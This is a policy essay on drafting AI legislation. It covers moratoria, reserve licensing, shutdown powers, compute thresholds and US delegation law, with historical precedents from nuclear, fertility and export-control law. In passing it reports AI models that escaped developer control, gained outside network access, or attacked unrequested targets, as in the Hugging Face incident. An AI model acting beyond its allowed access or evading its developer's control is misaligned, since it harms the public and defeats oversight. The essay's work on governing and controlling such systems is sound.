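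In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling, setting catch limits at zero. It promised to assess the decision's effects on whale stocks comprehensively by 1990 and then consider other limits. In 1994 it accepted a scientific method for calculating safe catches, but it has never used the method to allow a commercial hunt. New limits require a three-quarters majority, and many members now oppose whaling however large whale stocks are. Just Security says the moratorium has become a de facto ban. Norway, which formally objected to the moratorium, still hunts whales commercially, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to resume commercial whaling.

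Moratoria sometimes end as planned. In July 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In February 1975, participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety precautions under which most of the work could resume. In October 2014, the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza and some other viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, after issuing a policy for reviewing such experiments. In both cases, the people who started the pause could also end it, and they had set themselves a task they could finish.

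A Legal Planet post defends the Overshoot Commission for leaving open when its proposed moratorium would end, arguing that nobody can write down in advance what knowledge and governance would be enough. That is probably true, but a drafter can still specify who decides whether they are enough. A statute can let anyone petition a named body for a finding that the risk has become acceptable, give the body a year to answer with reasons, and allow an appeal to a court. Even if the body refused repeatedly, researchers would learn from its reasons what evidence was still missing. An expiry date would avoid the need for a finding, but it would end the ban whether or not the danger had passed.

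Some supporters of a moratorium would reject all this advice because they do not want the moratorium to end. Just Security expects that people who hope to prevent solar geoengineering would make a moratorium as hard to undo as they could. They can reasonably argue that developers of a technology that could do irreversible global harm should have to prove it safe, and that developers who can never do so should perhaps never build it. Supporters of the superintelligence statement could make the same argument for requiring scientific consensus. A vague ending condition also lets people who want a permanent ban and people who want a pause vote for the same text.

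That last advantage is short-lived. Legislators who voted for a pause will feel cheated when they find it cannot end, and countries can leave an international agreement, as Japan did. A lasting ban also needs penalties and inspectors, which drafters tend to leave out of a measure they have presented as temporary. For example, S. 4214 has no fines, and the 2010 decision is not binding. Sponsors who want a permanent ban do better to ask for one openly, as the sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act did, and let a later legislature repeal it if it was a mistake.

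## Holding a licensing power in reserve

A legislature can also use one statute to ban an activity and set out how it could later be permitted. Reserve licensing grants a power to license or restrict an activity before that power is needed, but allows its use only after a further decision. Legislators settle the question of principle at the start, including whether the activity could ever be lawful and who would regulate it. Whether it is safe enough is decided later, when there is evidence. That decision should take less time than passing a new act, because the definitions and penalties are already settled.

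A reserve power can also leave an activity lawful until an official restricts it. Whether the activity starts out banned or lawful matters most when officials do nothing, because it stays that way until they act. Most proposals for AI leave development lawful and give officials a power to stop it, whereas the best-documented success, a British fertility treatment, started from a ban.

### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

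Mitochondria, which supply a cell's power, have a little DNA of their own. Children inherit it from their mothers, and faults in it can cause incurable disease that kills in early childhood. Researchers at Newcastle University were developing a way for affected women to have healthy children by moving the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria.

The rule on "permitted" embryos that Parliament adopted in 2008 would have outlawed this treatment, because it lets doctors place an egg or embryo in a woman only if nobody has altered its nuclear or mitochondrial DNA. But the same section, 3ZA of the amended 1990 Act, includes an exception for ministers to use later. They can make regulations permitting an egg or embryo that has been through "a prescribed process designed to prevent the transmission of serious mitochondrial disease". According to the *Human Fertilisation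 and Embryology Act 2008 Explanatory Notes* (2008), the drafters also added a linked power to amend provisions of the older law that assumed a child came from only one woman's egg, in case ministers ever used the exception.

In 2010 the Newcastle researchers asked for the regulations. The Department of Health's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015* (2015) reports that the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), at the government's request, convened a panel of scientists, who reported in 2011, 2013 and 2014. They concluded that two techniques would work and found no evidence that either was unsafe, but wanted more experiments before any patient was treated. The HFEA also consulted the public in 2012. When the department published draft regulations in 2014, it received 1,857 responses. Of these, 83 percent only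 stated a view for or against, many of them prompted by organized campaigns. Most of the 316 people and groups who addressed the consultation questions agreed with the draft.

Ministers did not wait for the remaining experiments, because the regulations alone would not allow anyone to treat a patient. Both Houses of Parliament had to approve them. The Commons did so by 382 to 128 on February 3, 2015, as UK Parliament's *Commons debate statutory instrument on mitochondrial donation* (2015) records. Three weeks later the Lords voted 280 to 48 against an amendment that would have blocked the regulations, according to Law & Religion UK's *Mitochondrial donation approved in UK law* (2015).

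The regulations came into force on October 29, 2015. In a letter to clinics that day, HFEA's *Introduction of new licensing and regulatory system for mitochondrial donation* (2015), the regulator noted that no clinic in the world had yet offered the treatment. Three more decisions had to follow before one could:

1. The HFEA had to be satisfied that the techniques were safe and effective enough before any clinic could apply, as the panel's fourth review explains (HFEA, 2016). It gave cautious approval that December.
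2. A clinic needed specific permission, because its existing license did not cover the treatment. Newcastle's clinic got this in 2017.
3. For each patient, the HFEA had to find a particular risk of faulty mitochondria and a significant risk that a child with them would develop serious disease.

The Newcastle team reported its results in 2025. *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* reports that eight of the 22 women who started the procedure became pregnant, and that eight babies had been born, with one pregnancy continuing. The share of faulty mitochondrial DNA in the babies' blood ranged from undetectable to 16 percent. According to a companion paper, *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease*, all eight were healthy at birth. One later had an abnormal heart rhythm and high levels of fat in the blood, which responded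 to treatment, and another had a form of epilepsy that went away without treatment. All eight were developing normally.

Even with the reserve power, five years passed between Newcastle's request and the regulations. Most of that time went on science and consultation, which a new bill would have needed too. Nothing in the 2008 law obliged ministers to answer the request. But the power did let the government avoid reopening all of embryo law, which would have revived old arguments about cloning and research.

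Parliament could trust ministers with this decision because it had kept the decision narrow. A minister who wanted to allow gene editing against cystic fibrosis would have to ask Parliament for a new act. Even a third technique for mitochondrial disease would need new regulations, since the 2015 ones describe only two. During any delay, the treatment stayed illegal until somebody made the case for it, as Parliament intended.

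This design would be harder to apply to AI. The Department of Health expected 10 to 20 families a year to use the treatment at first, and only one clinic had the skills to provide it. That clinic had strong reasons to ask permission. An AI company that can train a model in its own data center might not have such reasons, and neither might its competitors.

### "Practical value" in American nuclear law

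The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own nuclear reactors in the United States. Congress expected a commercial industry but did not know when it would arrive, so it left the date to the regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission. Under section 102, the Commission could issue commercial licenses for a type of reactor once it found in writing that the type was "sufficiently developed to be of practical value for industrial or commercial purposes". Until then, section 104(b) allowed licenses for research and development that would help demonstrate that value.

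A research license was easier to hold than a commercial one, because Congress had told the Commission to regulate projects licensed for research as lightly as its duties allowed, and only commercial applicants had to go through an antitrust review by the Attorney General. Utilities therefore had no reason to want the finding.

The Commission never made the finding. Instead it licensed full-size power stations as research facilities, although they sold electricity to ordinary customers. In 1963 a New Jersey utility chose a reactor for its Oyster Creek plant because it expected nuclear power to be cheaper than coal, and other companies soon ordered dozens more. At the end of 1965 the Commission formally considered making the finding and declined, reasoning that nobody had yet shown what large plants would cost to build and run. That evidence could come only from large plants in operation, which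 took years to build, and by then the industry would have been commercial for years.

Small city-owned utilities objected because they feared that large companies would keep cheap nuclear power for themselves, and they wanted the antitrust review that came with a commercial license. Several, including Statesville, North Carolina, went to court, but in 1969 a federal appeals court upheld the Commission's practice. In December 1970 Congress removed the finding from the law and required commercial licenses, with antitrust review, for new commercial plants.

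The Commission reviewed the safety of the research plants too, so reactors were still regulated in the meantime. But the switch from one set of rules to the other failed. The Commission had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, and a finding would have burdened the companies it was encouraging. Inaction in the United States left companies with a license they preferred, whereas in Britain it would have left the treatment banned.

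Congress could have avoided the problem by choosing a countable trigger. If the commercial rules had begun when utilities ordered their tenth reactor without a government subsidy, the Commission would have had little to decide. Congress could also have let anyone petition for the finding and required the Commission to answer within six months.

A research exemption would do more damage in a law on AI. Suppose a legislature required a license for the commercial use of a self-improving system but let companies do research with one under light rules. A model that builds its successor is doing research, so the exemption would cover the activity that worried the legislature. Whether a license is required should depend on what the system can do and how much freedom it has, whatever the company calls the project.

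### California's shutdown orders and caps

On November 18, 2026, California's government published recommendations that would add two reserve powers to the state's AI law. One was the cap on recursive self-improvement, and the other would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. Newsom, who had vetoed a bill with shutdown duties two years earlier, now backed a shutdown power for the state itself.

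The other recommendations would make these powers easier to use. According to the California governor's announcement, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would also need verified protocols for containing their models and shutting them down. An annual drill would show whether the engineers who receive an order know how to carry it out. But a drill wouldn't help with copies outside the company's control, so the state would have to act before anyone stole or published the weights.

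A statute would need to define an emergency. Focal News reports that OpenAI has acknowledged 79 incidents, besides the Hugging Face breach, in which it lost control of models or they gained access to outside networks. If every such incident counted, the state could have ordered dozens of shutdowns. But the state could not have acted over Hugging Face under a definition limited to death or injury, which is the threshold SB 53 sets for reporting a loss of control. A better test might be whether a model is still acting outside its developer's control and the developer cannot show that it can stop the model.

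Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Legislators began sooner, introducing a package on December 7 that would place a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and ensure there are emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

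The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, introduced the same day, would add a waiting period to its cap on computing, so that companies could not immediately use a new model internally to train others. The emergency services office would have to review both limits every quarter, which would make the decision harder to avoid than the nuclear finding was. Each review would also give companies a chance to lobby for looser limits.

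### Amodei's power to block training

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up AI development, and the Hugging Face incident had shown that a large group of agents could attack targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two would now be well spent.

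*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a limit on the pace of the whole industry. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

The second element contains the reserve power, which would let the government block "both commercial model releases and internal frontier training/deployments" that posed an unacceptable risk (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for these decisions, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Under the fifth element, an agency could also block models that passed a capability threshold without matching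 improvements in safety and security. The commentator Parekh (2026, *AI: Reset to Zero* newsletter) calls the combination "something close to a license to train", because the agency could act even without an imminent danger. Amodei prefers this to a cap on research computing because it rewards companies for making their models safer.

The same day, OpenAI's leaders published an essay that also called for shared limits on capability. Parekh notes that the essay gave the government no role and proposed no means of enforcement.

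The speed limit would bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones for 60 to 90 days after training it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and Parekh says the company may still use the model for safety and security research during those 14 days. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment.

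A waiting period works well with a power to block. American merger law combines the two. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then usually wait 30 days, during which officials can investigate or go to court. If an AI statute worked the same way, the dangerous use would stay on hold while the agency studied the model, and officials would not have to issue an emergency order to gain time. The agency would still need enough staff to finish within 90 days, and the company would need a clear test for "significantly" more capable. Without a clear test, the company could call each model a modest update and never trigger the waiting period.

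### The AI Futures Project's four options

The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts and policy proposals on advanced AI, set out a fuller range of measures in August 2026. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes its proposals as tentative and its figures as examples or best guesses.

| Option | Suggested figure | What someone has to check |
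|---|---|---|
| A temporary pause on improving frontier models | For example, 100 percent of computing goes to running models for customers | Whether the company is doing any training or research |
| Minimum shares of computing | 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety work whose code and outputs the company publishes | How the company uses its chips, and how fast capabilities rise |
| Only older models may automate AI research | At least 9 months since the model finished training | Which model did the work |
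| A maximum level of risk | Less than 1 percent existential risk per month | The judgment of outside risk assessors |

Lifland and colleagues would start with the simplest measure and move toward more effective ones that are harder to carry out, choosing either the minimum shares or the age rule. They think the government could require a pause with almost no preparation. A legislature could enact the whole sequence at once and let an agency move from one stage to the next, which would be reserve licensing with several steps.

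The minimum shares are strict, leaving at most 5 percent of a company's computing for everything else, including capability research. The publication rule is a clever way to avoid arguments over what counts as safety work, because a company that used the 25 percent to improve its models would have to publish the results for its competitors to use. Publication could also help people who want to build dangerous systems, so the rule's limited exceptions would need careful drafting.

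The risk limit has the opposite weakness. A company that stayed just under 1 percent every month would run a risk of about 11 percent over a year. If the limit applied to each company separately and five companies independently ran that risk, the total would be about 45 percent, which no legislature would knowingly vote for. A lower limit would be easier to defend but no easier to measure, since assessors cannot check an estimate of extinction risk against past cases. Lifland and colleagues consider a risk limit the best option if a government carries it out well, but concede that its subjectivity makes it "less robust to government malice and/or incompetence".

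The age rule is a much longer version of Amodei's waiting period. Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 90 days and immediately starts the next.

| Wait before a model may help with AI research | Effect on the company |
|---|---|
| 14 days | The newest model can help build its successor for 76 of the 90 days |
| 60 days | It can help for 30 days |
| 90 days | It becomes available just as its successor is finished |
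| 9 months | The newest model available for research is three generations old |

On these assumptions, Anthropic's own 14 days would change little. The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a similar complaint (Häggström, 2026, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months if each delayed the next model by its full length, but they probably would not, because staff could keep working with older models in the meantime. Häggström thinks companies should stop altogether.

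### Licensing without a statute

In mid-2026 the United States government controlled the release of advanced models without passing a licensing law. The June executive order's voluntary scheme let officials see a model up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But the export control directive of June 12 led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable until July 1, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

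An important advantage of the informal system is that it let officials act in days, against particular models, without defining a capability or choosing a threshold. A statute that took two years to write might not have covered these models.

But a company that receives a request instead of an order has little to challenge in court. It also cannot plan, because it does not know what would satisfy the officials. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI alike or what either company did to get its model cleared. Export controls are also poorly suited to this purpose, because they exist to keep technology from foreigners, and a model that escapes its developer's control may never leave the country.

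This weakens the objection that reserve licensing would give the government a new power over AI companies. The government had already found a way to hold back a model, and a statute would at least require it to state its reasons.

### Regulatory capture and abuse of power

Critics suspect that a company asking for regulation hopes to gain from it. In *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), the conservative outlet The Patriot Post asks who would benefit most from the proposed rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf accepts that the race between companies is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning it when Amodei proposed to slow it down. He also asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Amodei agrees with him on that point in a later essay, where he warns that one company's defection could put the public at risk and asks for rules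 that bind everyone.

The charge of capture is more serious for some rules than others. A waiting period burdens the leader most, because it applies to whoever has just trained the most capable model, while companies behind the frontier can keep using their own models. Testing and paperwork favor large companies, which can spread the cost over more sales, though Amodei would apply the framework only to companies at or near the frontier. A capability threshold could protect the leader if its existing models passed the threshold before the law took effect. The legislature can prevent that by applying the same conditions to models already in use and by barring companies from choosing their own testers.

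A captured regulator can also fail to act, as may have happened in the nuclear case. A right to petition and appeal, like the one suggested for ending a moratorium, would guard against that.

Officials could also abuse a power to stop a model. They might block a company that had criticized the government, or threaten to do so in order to win some unrelated favor. Automatic rules leave less room for this. Anyone with the training records can check whether a model is nine months old, whereas a finding of "unacceptable risk" depends on who makes it. But an automatic rule holds up a safe model as long as a dangerous one, so a legislature will probably want to keep some discretion and limit how officials use it. A clause for emergency orders might read:

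> The Commissioner may order a developer to stop training or using a frontier model if there is clear evidence that the model is acting, or is about to act, outside the developer's control. The order must give reasons and go no further than the danger requires. It lapses after 14 days unless a court extends it. The Commissioner must publish the order and the reasons within 30 days, omitting only details that would help someone cause harm.

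Fourteen days is also the usual limit on a temporary restraining order that an American federal court issues without hearing the other side. The limit lets the Commissioner act before the evidence is complete but puts the decision before a judge soon afterward. The requirement to publish applies even after an order lapses, so the Commissioner could not pressure a company with a series of short secret orders. Informal requests need a separate rule, or officials would go on making them. The statute could require the Commissioner to record every request to delay or limit a model, whether or not the company agreed to it, and send the record to the legislature.

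## Deciding who may change the law

Changing a threshold changes the law for every developer, unlike an emergency order, which affects one model. Thresholds will have to change fairly often, because training methods improve by an estimated sixfold a year. The drafter can leave changes to the legislature, have an agency advise the legislature, let an agency make the changes, or write a formula that moves the threshold automatically.

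| Who changes the threshold | Example | Time a change takes | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legislature | The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act | Under eight months in that case, often years | The threshold stays where it is |
| The legislature, on an agency's advice | California's SB 53 | Usually about a year after the advice | The threshold stays where it is |
| An agency | The European Commission, under the AI Act | Drafting time, then normally three months for objections | The threshold stays where it is |
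| A formula in the text | An early draft of California's SB 1047 | None | The threshold keeps moving, even if the formula is wrong |

### California's yearly advice

Under SB 53, the Department of Technology advises the Legislature on the law's definitions. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the department must follow any federal definition that suits the act's purposes and consult companies, academics and open-source developers. It must also favor tests that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers determine before training whether the law will apply.

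Those criteria favor compute or revenue over capability, because nobody can test a model before training it. But the department must also make sure "frontier model" describes models at the frontier, and the 10^26 threshold misses most of the models Anthropic released in 2026. A lower compute threshold would cover more of the frontier but would be no easier for outsiders to verify.

The Legislature does not have to vote on the advice. If it passed a change in 2027, the new definition would normally take effect on January 1, 2028, 27 months after Governor Newsom signed SB 53. If the number of operations needed for the same result falls sixfold a year, a result that took 10^26 operations at the signing would then take about 1.8 × 10^24. Legislators can make a bill effective immediately, but only with a two-thirds vote in each house.

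Leaving the decision with elected members is reasonable when a law mainly requires reports, since an outdated definition then deprives the state of information. It would be much riskier if the same definition determined which models needed a license. Singer and colleagues expect California's early choices, including which companies to cover, to shape how the state manages risk for years.

### What SB 1047 would have done

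California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, went through two other designs. As introduced in February 2024, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks. The second test set no compute threshold, so it would still have covered a model that later matched that performance with a tenth of the compute.

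The clause would have been hard to apply. No developer was publicly known to have trained a model with 10^26 operations when the bill appeared, so a company would have had to compare its model with one that might not exist. Legislators dropped the clause. The final bill set the threshold at 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost, and let the state's Government Operations Agency choose a new number of operations from January 2027.

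The agency could not have changed the $100 million condition. At the chip prices used earlier for compute thresholds, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, so lowering the compute threshold below that would have brought in no more models. A drafter who delegates the power to change a threshold should check that a second, fixed condition doesn't make the change ineffective.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then convened the expert group whose report shaped SB 53, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and gave no agency the power to change it.

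### The European Commission's power

The EU's AI Act lets an agency change the law's compute threshold. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act lets the Commission change or add to less essential parts of a law. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators, so it could introduce a capability index without a new statute.

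Article 97 limits the power in several ways:

1. It lasts five years from August 1, 2024, then renews for another five unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects at least three months before the end.
2. The Commission must consult experts from the member states before it adopts a change.
3. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. An objection from either one blocks the change.
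4. Either can revoke the power at any time.

Parliament can object only by a majority of all its members, not just of those voting, and it cannot rewrite the change. The Commission can therefore act fairly quickly unless opposition is strong.

The European Commission had not updated the threshold by July 27, 2026. The text on its *Article 51* page, which bears that date, still gives 10^25. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

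The legislature could also have changed the threshold. The Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act on November 19, 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act* (2026), and legislators adopted the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) on July 8, 2026, without changing the threshold.

One reason for the delay may be that "when necessary" sets no deadline. The Omnibus does set one for delegated acts on a different subject, the overlap between the AI Act and older product safety laws. Those are due by August 2, 2027, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page.

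Article 51(3) also leaves unclear whether the threshold should go up or down. It lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to amend it, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because cheaper computing brings more ordinary models above it. Concern that tens of models will soon qualify is also a reason to raise it, and concern about bioweapons is a reason to lower it. The Commission can still designate individual models below the threshold, so failing to amend it does less harm in Europe than it would in California.

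### Export limits on supercomputers

The United States has much more experience of changing a computing threshold. From the early 1990s it required licenses to export computers above a certain speed, because such machines could help other countries design nuclear weapons and break codes. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) lists the successive limits. The figures below from 1996 onward are for civilian buyers in about 50 countries of concern, including China, Russia, India and Israel.

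| Year | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Presidents raised the limit nearly a thousandfold in ten years, about doubling it every year. They could do this because the law let them set the number without a vote in Congress.

Congress acted after companies exported several computers without licenses in 1997 to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China, according to *Export Controls* (1999), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. That November, Congress passed a defense act that required exporters to notify the government before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a country of concern. If one of five senior officials objected within 10 days, the exporter needed a license. The President could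 raise the 2,000 MTOPS threshold, but only after sending Congress a report and then waiting 180 days.

The 180-day wait before a new notice level took effect was too long for the technology. From July 1999 the government planned to review its limits every six months, so each new notice level took effect about when the next was due. President Clinton reported a level of 28,000 MTOPS on August 30, 2000, and it took effect on February 26, 2001, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000). By then Clinton had already announced a license limit of 85,000. In a speech in the Congressional Record, the speaker complained that products with a "3-month innovation cycle" faced a 180-day wait, while taking tanks or warships off the list of controlled weapons required only 30 days.

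In 2000 the House voted 415 to 8 to cut the computer export review period to 60 days (Odessey, *House Passes Provision to Cut Computer Export Review to 60 Days*, 2000). The Senate agreed by 86 to 11, although the administration had asked for 30 days (Disarmament Diplomacy, *Senate Relaxes Computer Export Regulations*, 2000). The 60-day period became law that October.

The harm caused by the wait outweighed the benefit of the reports. The 1997 act, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, required each report to cover whether other countries could supply machines at the new level, every significant military use of them, and the effect on national security. GAO found in November 1999 that the first report did not fully meet these requirements. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reached the same conclusion about the report on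 the 2006 change. The new limits took effect anyway, because the act set no consequence for an inadequate report.

Officials mostly justified each increase by what buyers could already get. In 1999 they called machines of 6,500 MTOPS or less "uncontrollable" (Federal Register, 1999). The 2002 limit matched a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips. Raising the limits was sensible in one way, since a license achieves little if the buyer can get the same machine elsewhere. But the military uses were still dangerous. Engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a computer of 958 MTOPS, about a two-hundredth of the 2002 limit.

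### Why the measure itself had to go

Changing the MTOPS limit could not make MTOPS a better measure. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had linked ordinary uncontrolled computers into clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit of 28,000. One of the clusters pictured in the report was in India, a country of concern. Government experts and computer companies told GAO that MTOPS had become an "outdated and invalid" way to decide which machines needed a license.

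The government replaced MTOPS in April 2006, after agreeing on a new measure with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, 40 states that coordinate export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS counted short, simple operations that had become common in cheap chips, so it could overstate a machine's scientific power by a factor of two. MTOPS also did not distinguish clusters of ordinary processors from vector supercomputers, specialized machines that apply one instruction to many numbers at once and had greater military value.

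The new formula counts only high-precision arithmetic and multiplies the speed by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second, so a vector machine needed a license above about 0.83 trillion operations a second, and an ordinary cluster above 2.5 trillion. With different weights, officials could relax controls on common machines and keep them on rare ones.

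The 1997 act let the President change the level of performance but named the old measure. McLoughlin and Fergusson thought that replacing the measure might need Congress's approval. The President sent Congress a report on the new formula and went ahead with it. The duty to report continued for many years after the old measure was replaced, and officials were still sending reports in 2016, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*. The bureau also admitted in 2006 that it had "repeatedly overlooked" a figure of 500 MTOPS in a section on reviewing license applications while raising the main limit several times. A statute should state its threshold once and have every other section refer to it.

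Lowering an AI threshold may be politically harder than raising the export limit was. Each rise in the export limit freed companies from a burden, so they lobbied for it. A compute threshold that tracks a fixed danger has to fall, which burdens companies that were previously exempt. They will oppose the change, and few people will lobby as hard for it. An agency that is allowed but not required to lower the threshold may therefore never do it.

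### A threshold that moves by formula

A formula avoids that problem because the legislature takes the unpopular decision once. If a threshold starts at 10^26 operations and falls by a fixed factor *r* every year, then after *t* years it is

> 10^26 ÷ r^t

If the threshold falls sixfold each year, after three years it is 10^26 ÷ 216, or about 4.6 × 10^23. If it falls threefold each year, it is 10^26 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24. The second figure is eight times the first because a twofold error in the yearly rate compounds over three years.

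At the same chip prices, a developer could reach the lower threshold for about $640,000 and the higher one for about $5.1 million. Many startups and university groups fall between the two. Pretraining a model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, so the law would cover the model under the sixfold formula but not under the threefold one.

If methods improved threefold a year and the law assumed sixfold, it would regulate every developer in that range without good reason. If the law assumed threefold and the true rate was sixfold, it would miss models up to eight times above the level that worried the legislature. The better assumption depends on what the law requires. If it requires only a short report, covering too many developers does little harm, but a license requirement might force a university group out of the field.

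The legislature can reduce the error by choosing a middle rate and having an agency correct it. Halving the threshold every six months cuts it fourfold each year, to about 1.6 × 10^24 after three years. If the true rate lies between threefold and sixfold a year, that figure is at most 3.4 times too high or 2.4 times too low. The formula then only has to be roughly right until the next review.

### What American courts allow

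American courts have accepted for more than 200 years that Congress may pass a law whose effect depends on a later event. In 1810 Congress provided that if Britain or France stopped violating American neutral trade, and the President proclaimed that it had, trade restrictions would revive against the other country. President Madison proclaimed that France had stopped. When officials seized a cargo from Liverpool, its owner argued that Congress had handed its legislative power to the President. In *The Brig Aurora* (1813), the Supreme Court held that Congress could revive a law conditionally. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), it upheld a similar tariff law, reasoning that the President had only to find that the event had happened.

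A power to choose a new threshold needs more legal support than a capability trigger that an official applies by finding a fact. It also needs more than a formula, because with a formula Congress itself has chosen how the threshold will move. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress cannot give away its power to legislate, but it may leave decisions to an agency if the statute sets an "intelligible principle" to guide them. This test, from a 1928 case, is easy to pass. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes under the doctrine only twice, both in 1935, according to a Harvard Law Review comment, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

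The Supreme Court's decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) is helpful to drafters because it upheld a law that lets an agency update a program as technology changes. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to subsidize an "evolving level" of telecommunications services and to review that level periodically as technology advanced. Challengers said this let the agency redefine the program as it liked. Six justices disagreed, because the agency could fund only essential, widely used and affordable services for the groups Congress had listed. They also rejected the argument that Congress had to set a numerical limit on the money the agency raised. Three justices dissented. *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine*, published by the Cato Institute, argues that nothing in the Court's precedents prevents it from striking down a law in future for delegating too much power.

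Drug law offers an even closer precedent, because chemists kept inventing drugs that no statute listed. Congress let the Attorney General temporarily ban a new drug after finding an "imminent hazard to the public safety". In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Court unanimously upheld this power, although people could go to prison for making a temporarily banned drug. The statute required the Attorney General to weigh specified factors and publish a notice 30 days before a ban, which lapsed after a year unless officials extended it.

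Since *Loper Bright* (2024), federal judges choose the best reading of an ambiguous statute themselves, instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. If Congress regulated "frontier models" without defining the term, an agency could not count on courts to accept its definition. But the Court added that Congress may expressly authorize an agency to define a term, and that judges then check only whether the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly. A drafter should therefore write that the agency "may by rule change the threshold", rather than rely on a court to find that power in a vague word. Judges may read even an express power narrowly. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers' Research* points out that Justice Kagan cited *Loper Bright* while reading the FCC's power more narrowly than its opponents did.

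### The tariff ruling of 2026

The major questions doctrine applies when an agency claims very large powers from general words in a statute. The Supreme Court split over it in February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. President Trump had imposed tariffs under a 1977 emergency statute that let the President "regulate" imports. Six justices held that the power to regulate did not include the power to tax, but only three of them relied on the doctrine (The Regulatory Review, *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, 2026). Chief Justice Roberts wrote for those three that a "reasonable interpreter" would expect Congress to delegate such a power clearly (Venable, 2026). He also rejected any exception for emergency statutes or foreign affairs (Reason, 2026).

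In *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*, published by the Yale Journal on Regulation, Max Sarinsky concludes that at least five justices, and probably six, would apply the major questions doctrine only if the claimed power is new, transforms the agency's role, and has great economic and political significance. He also finds that a majority treats the doctrine as a guide to the best reading of a statute, not as a requirement for special wording. If Sarinsky is right, a routine cut in a compute threshold under an express power is fairly safe from legal challenge. A court would be much more likely to reject an agency's use of a power to "regulate" AI models to halt all large training runs. The statute should therefore name each major power, such as stopping training or requiring a license.

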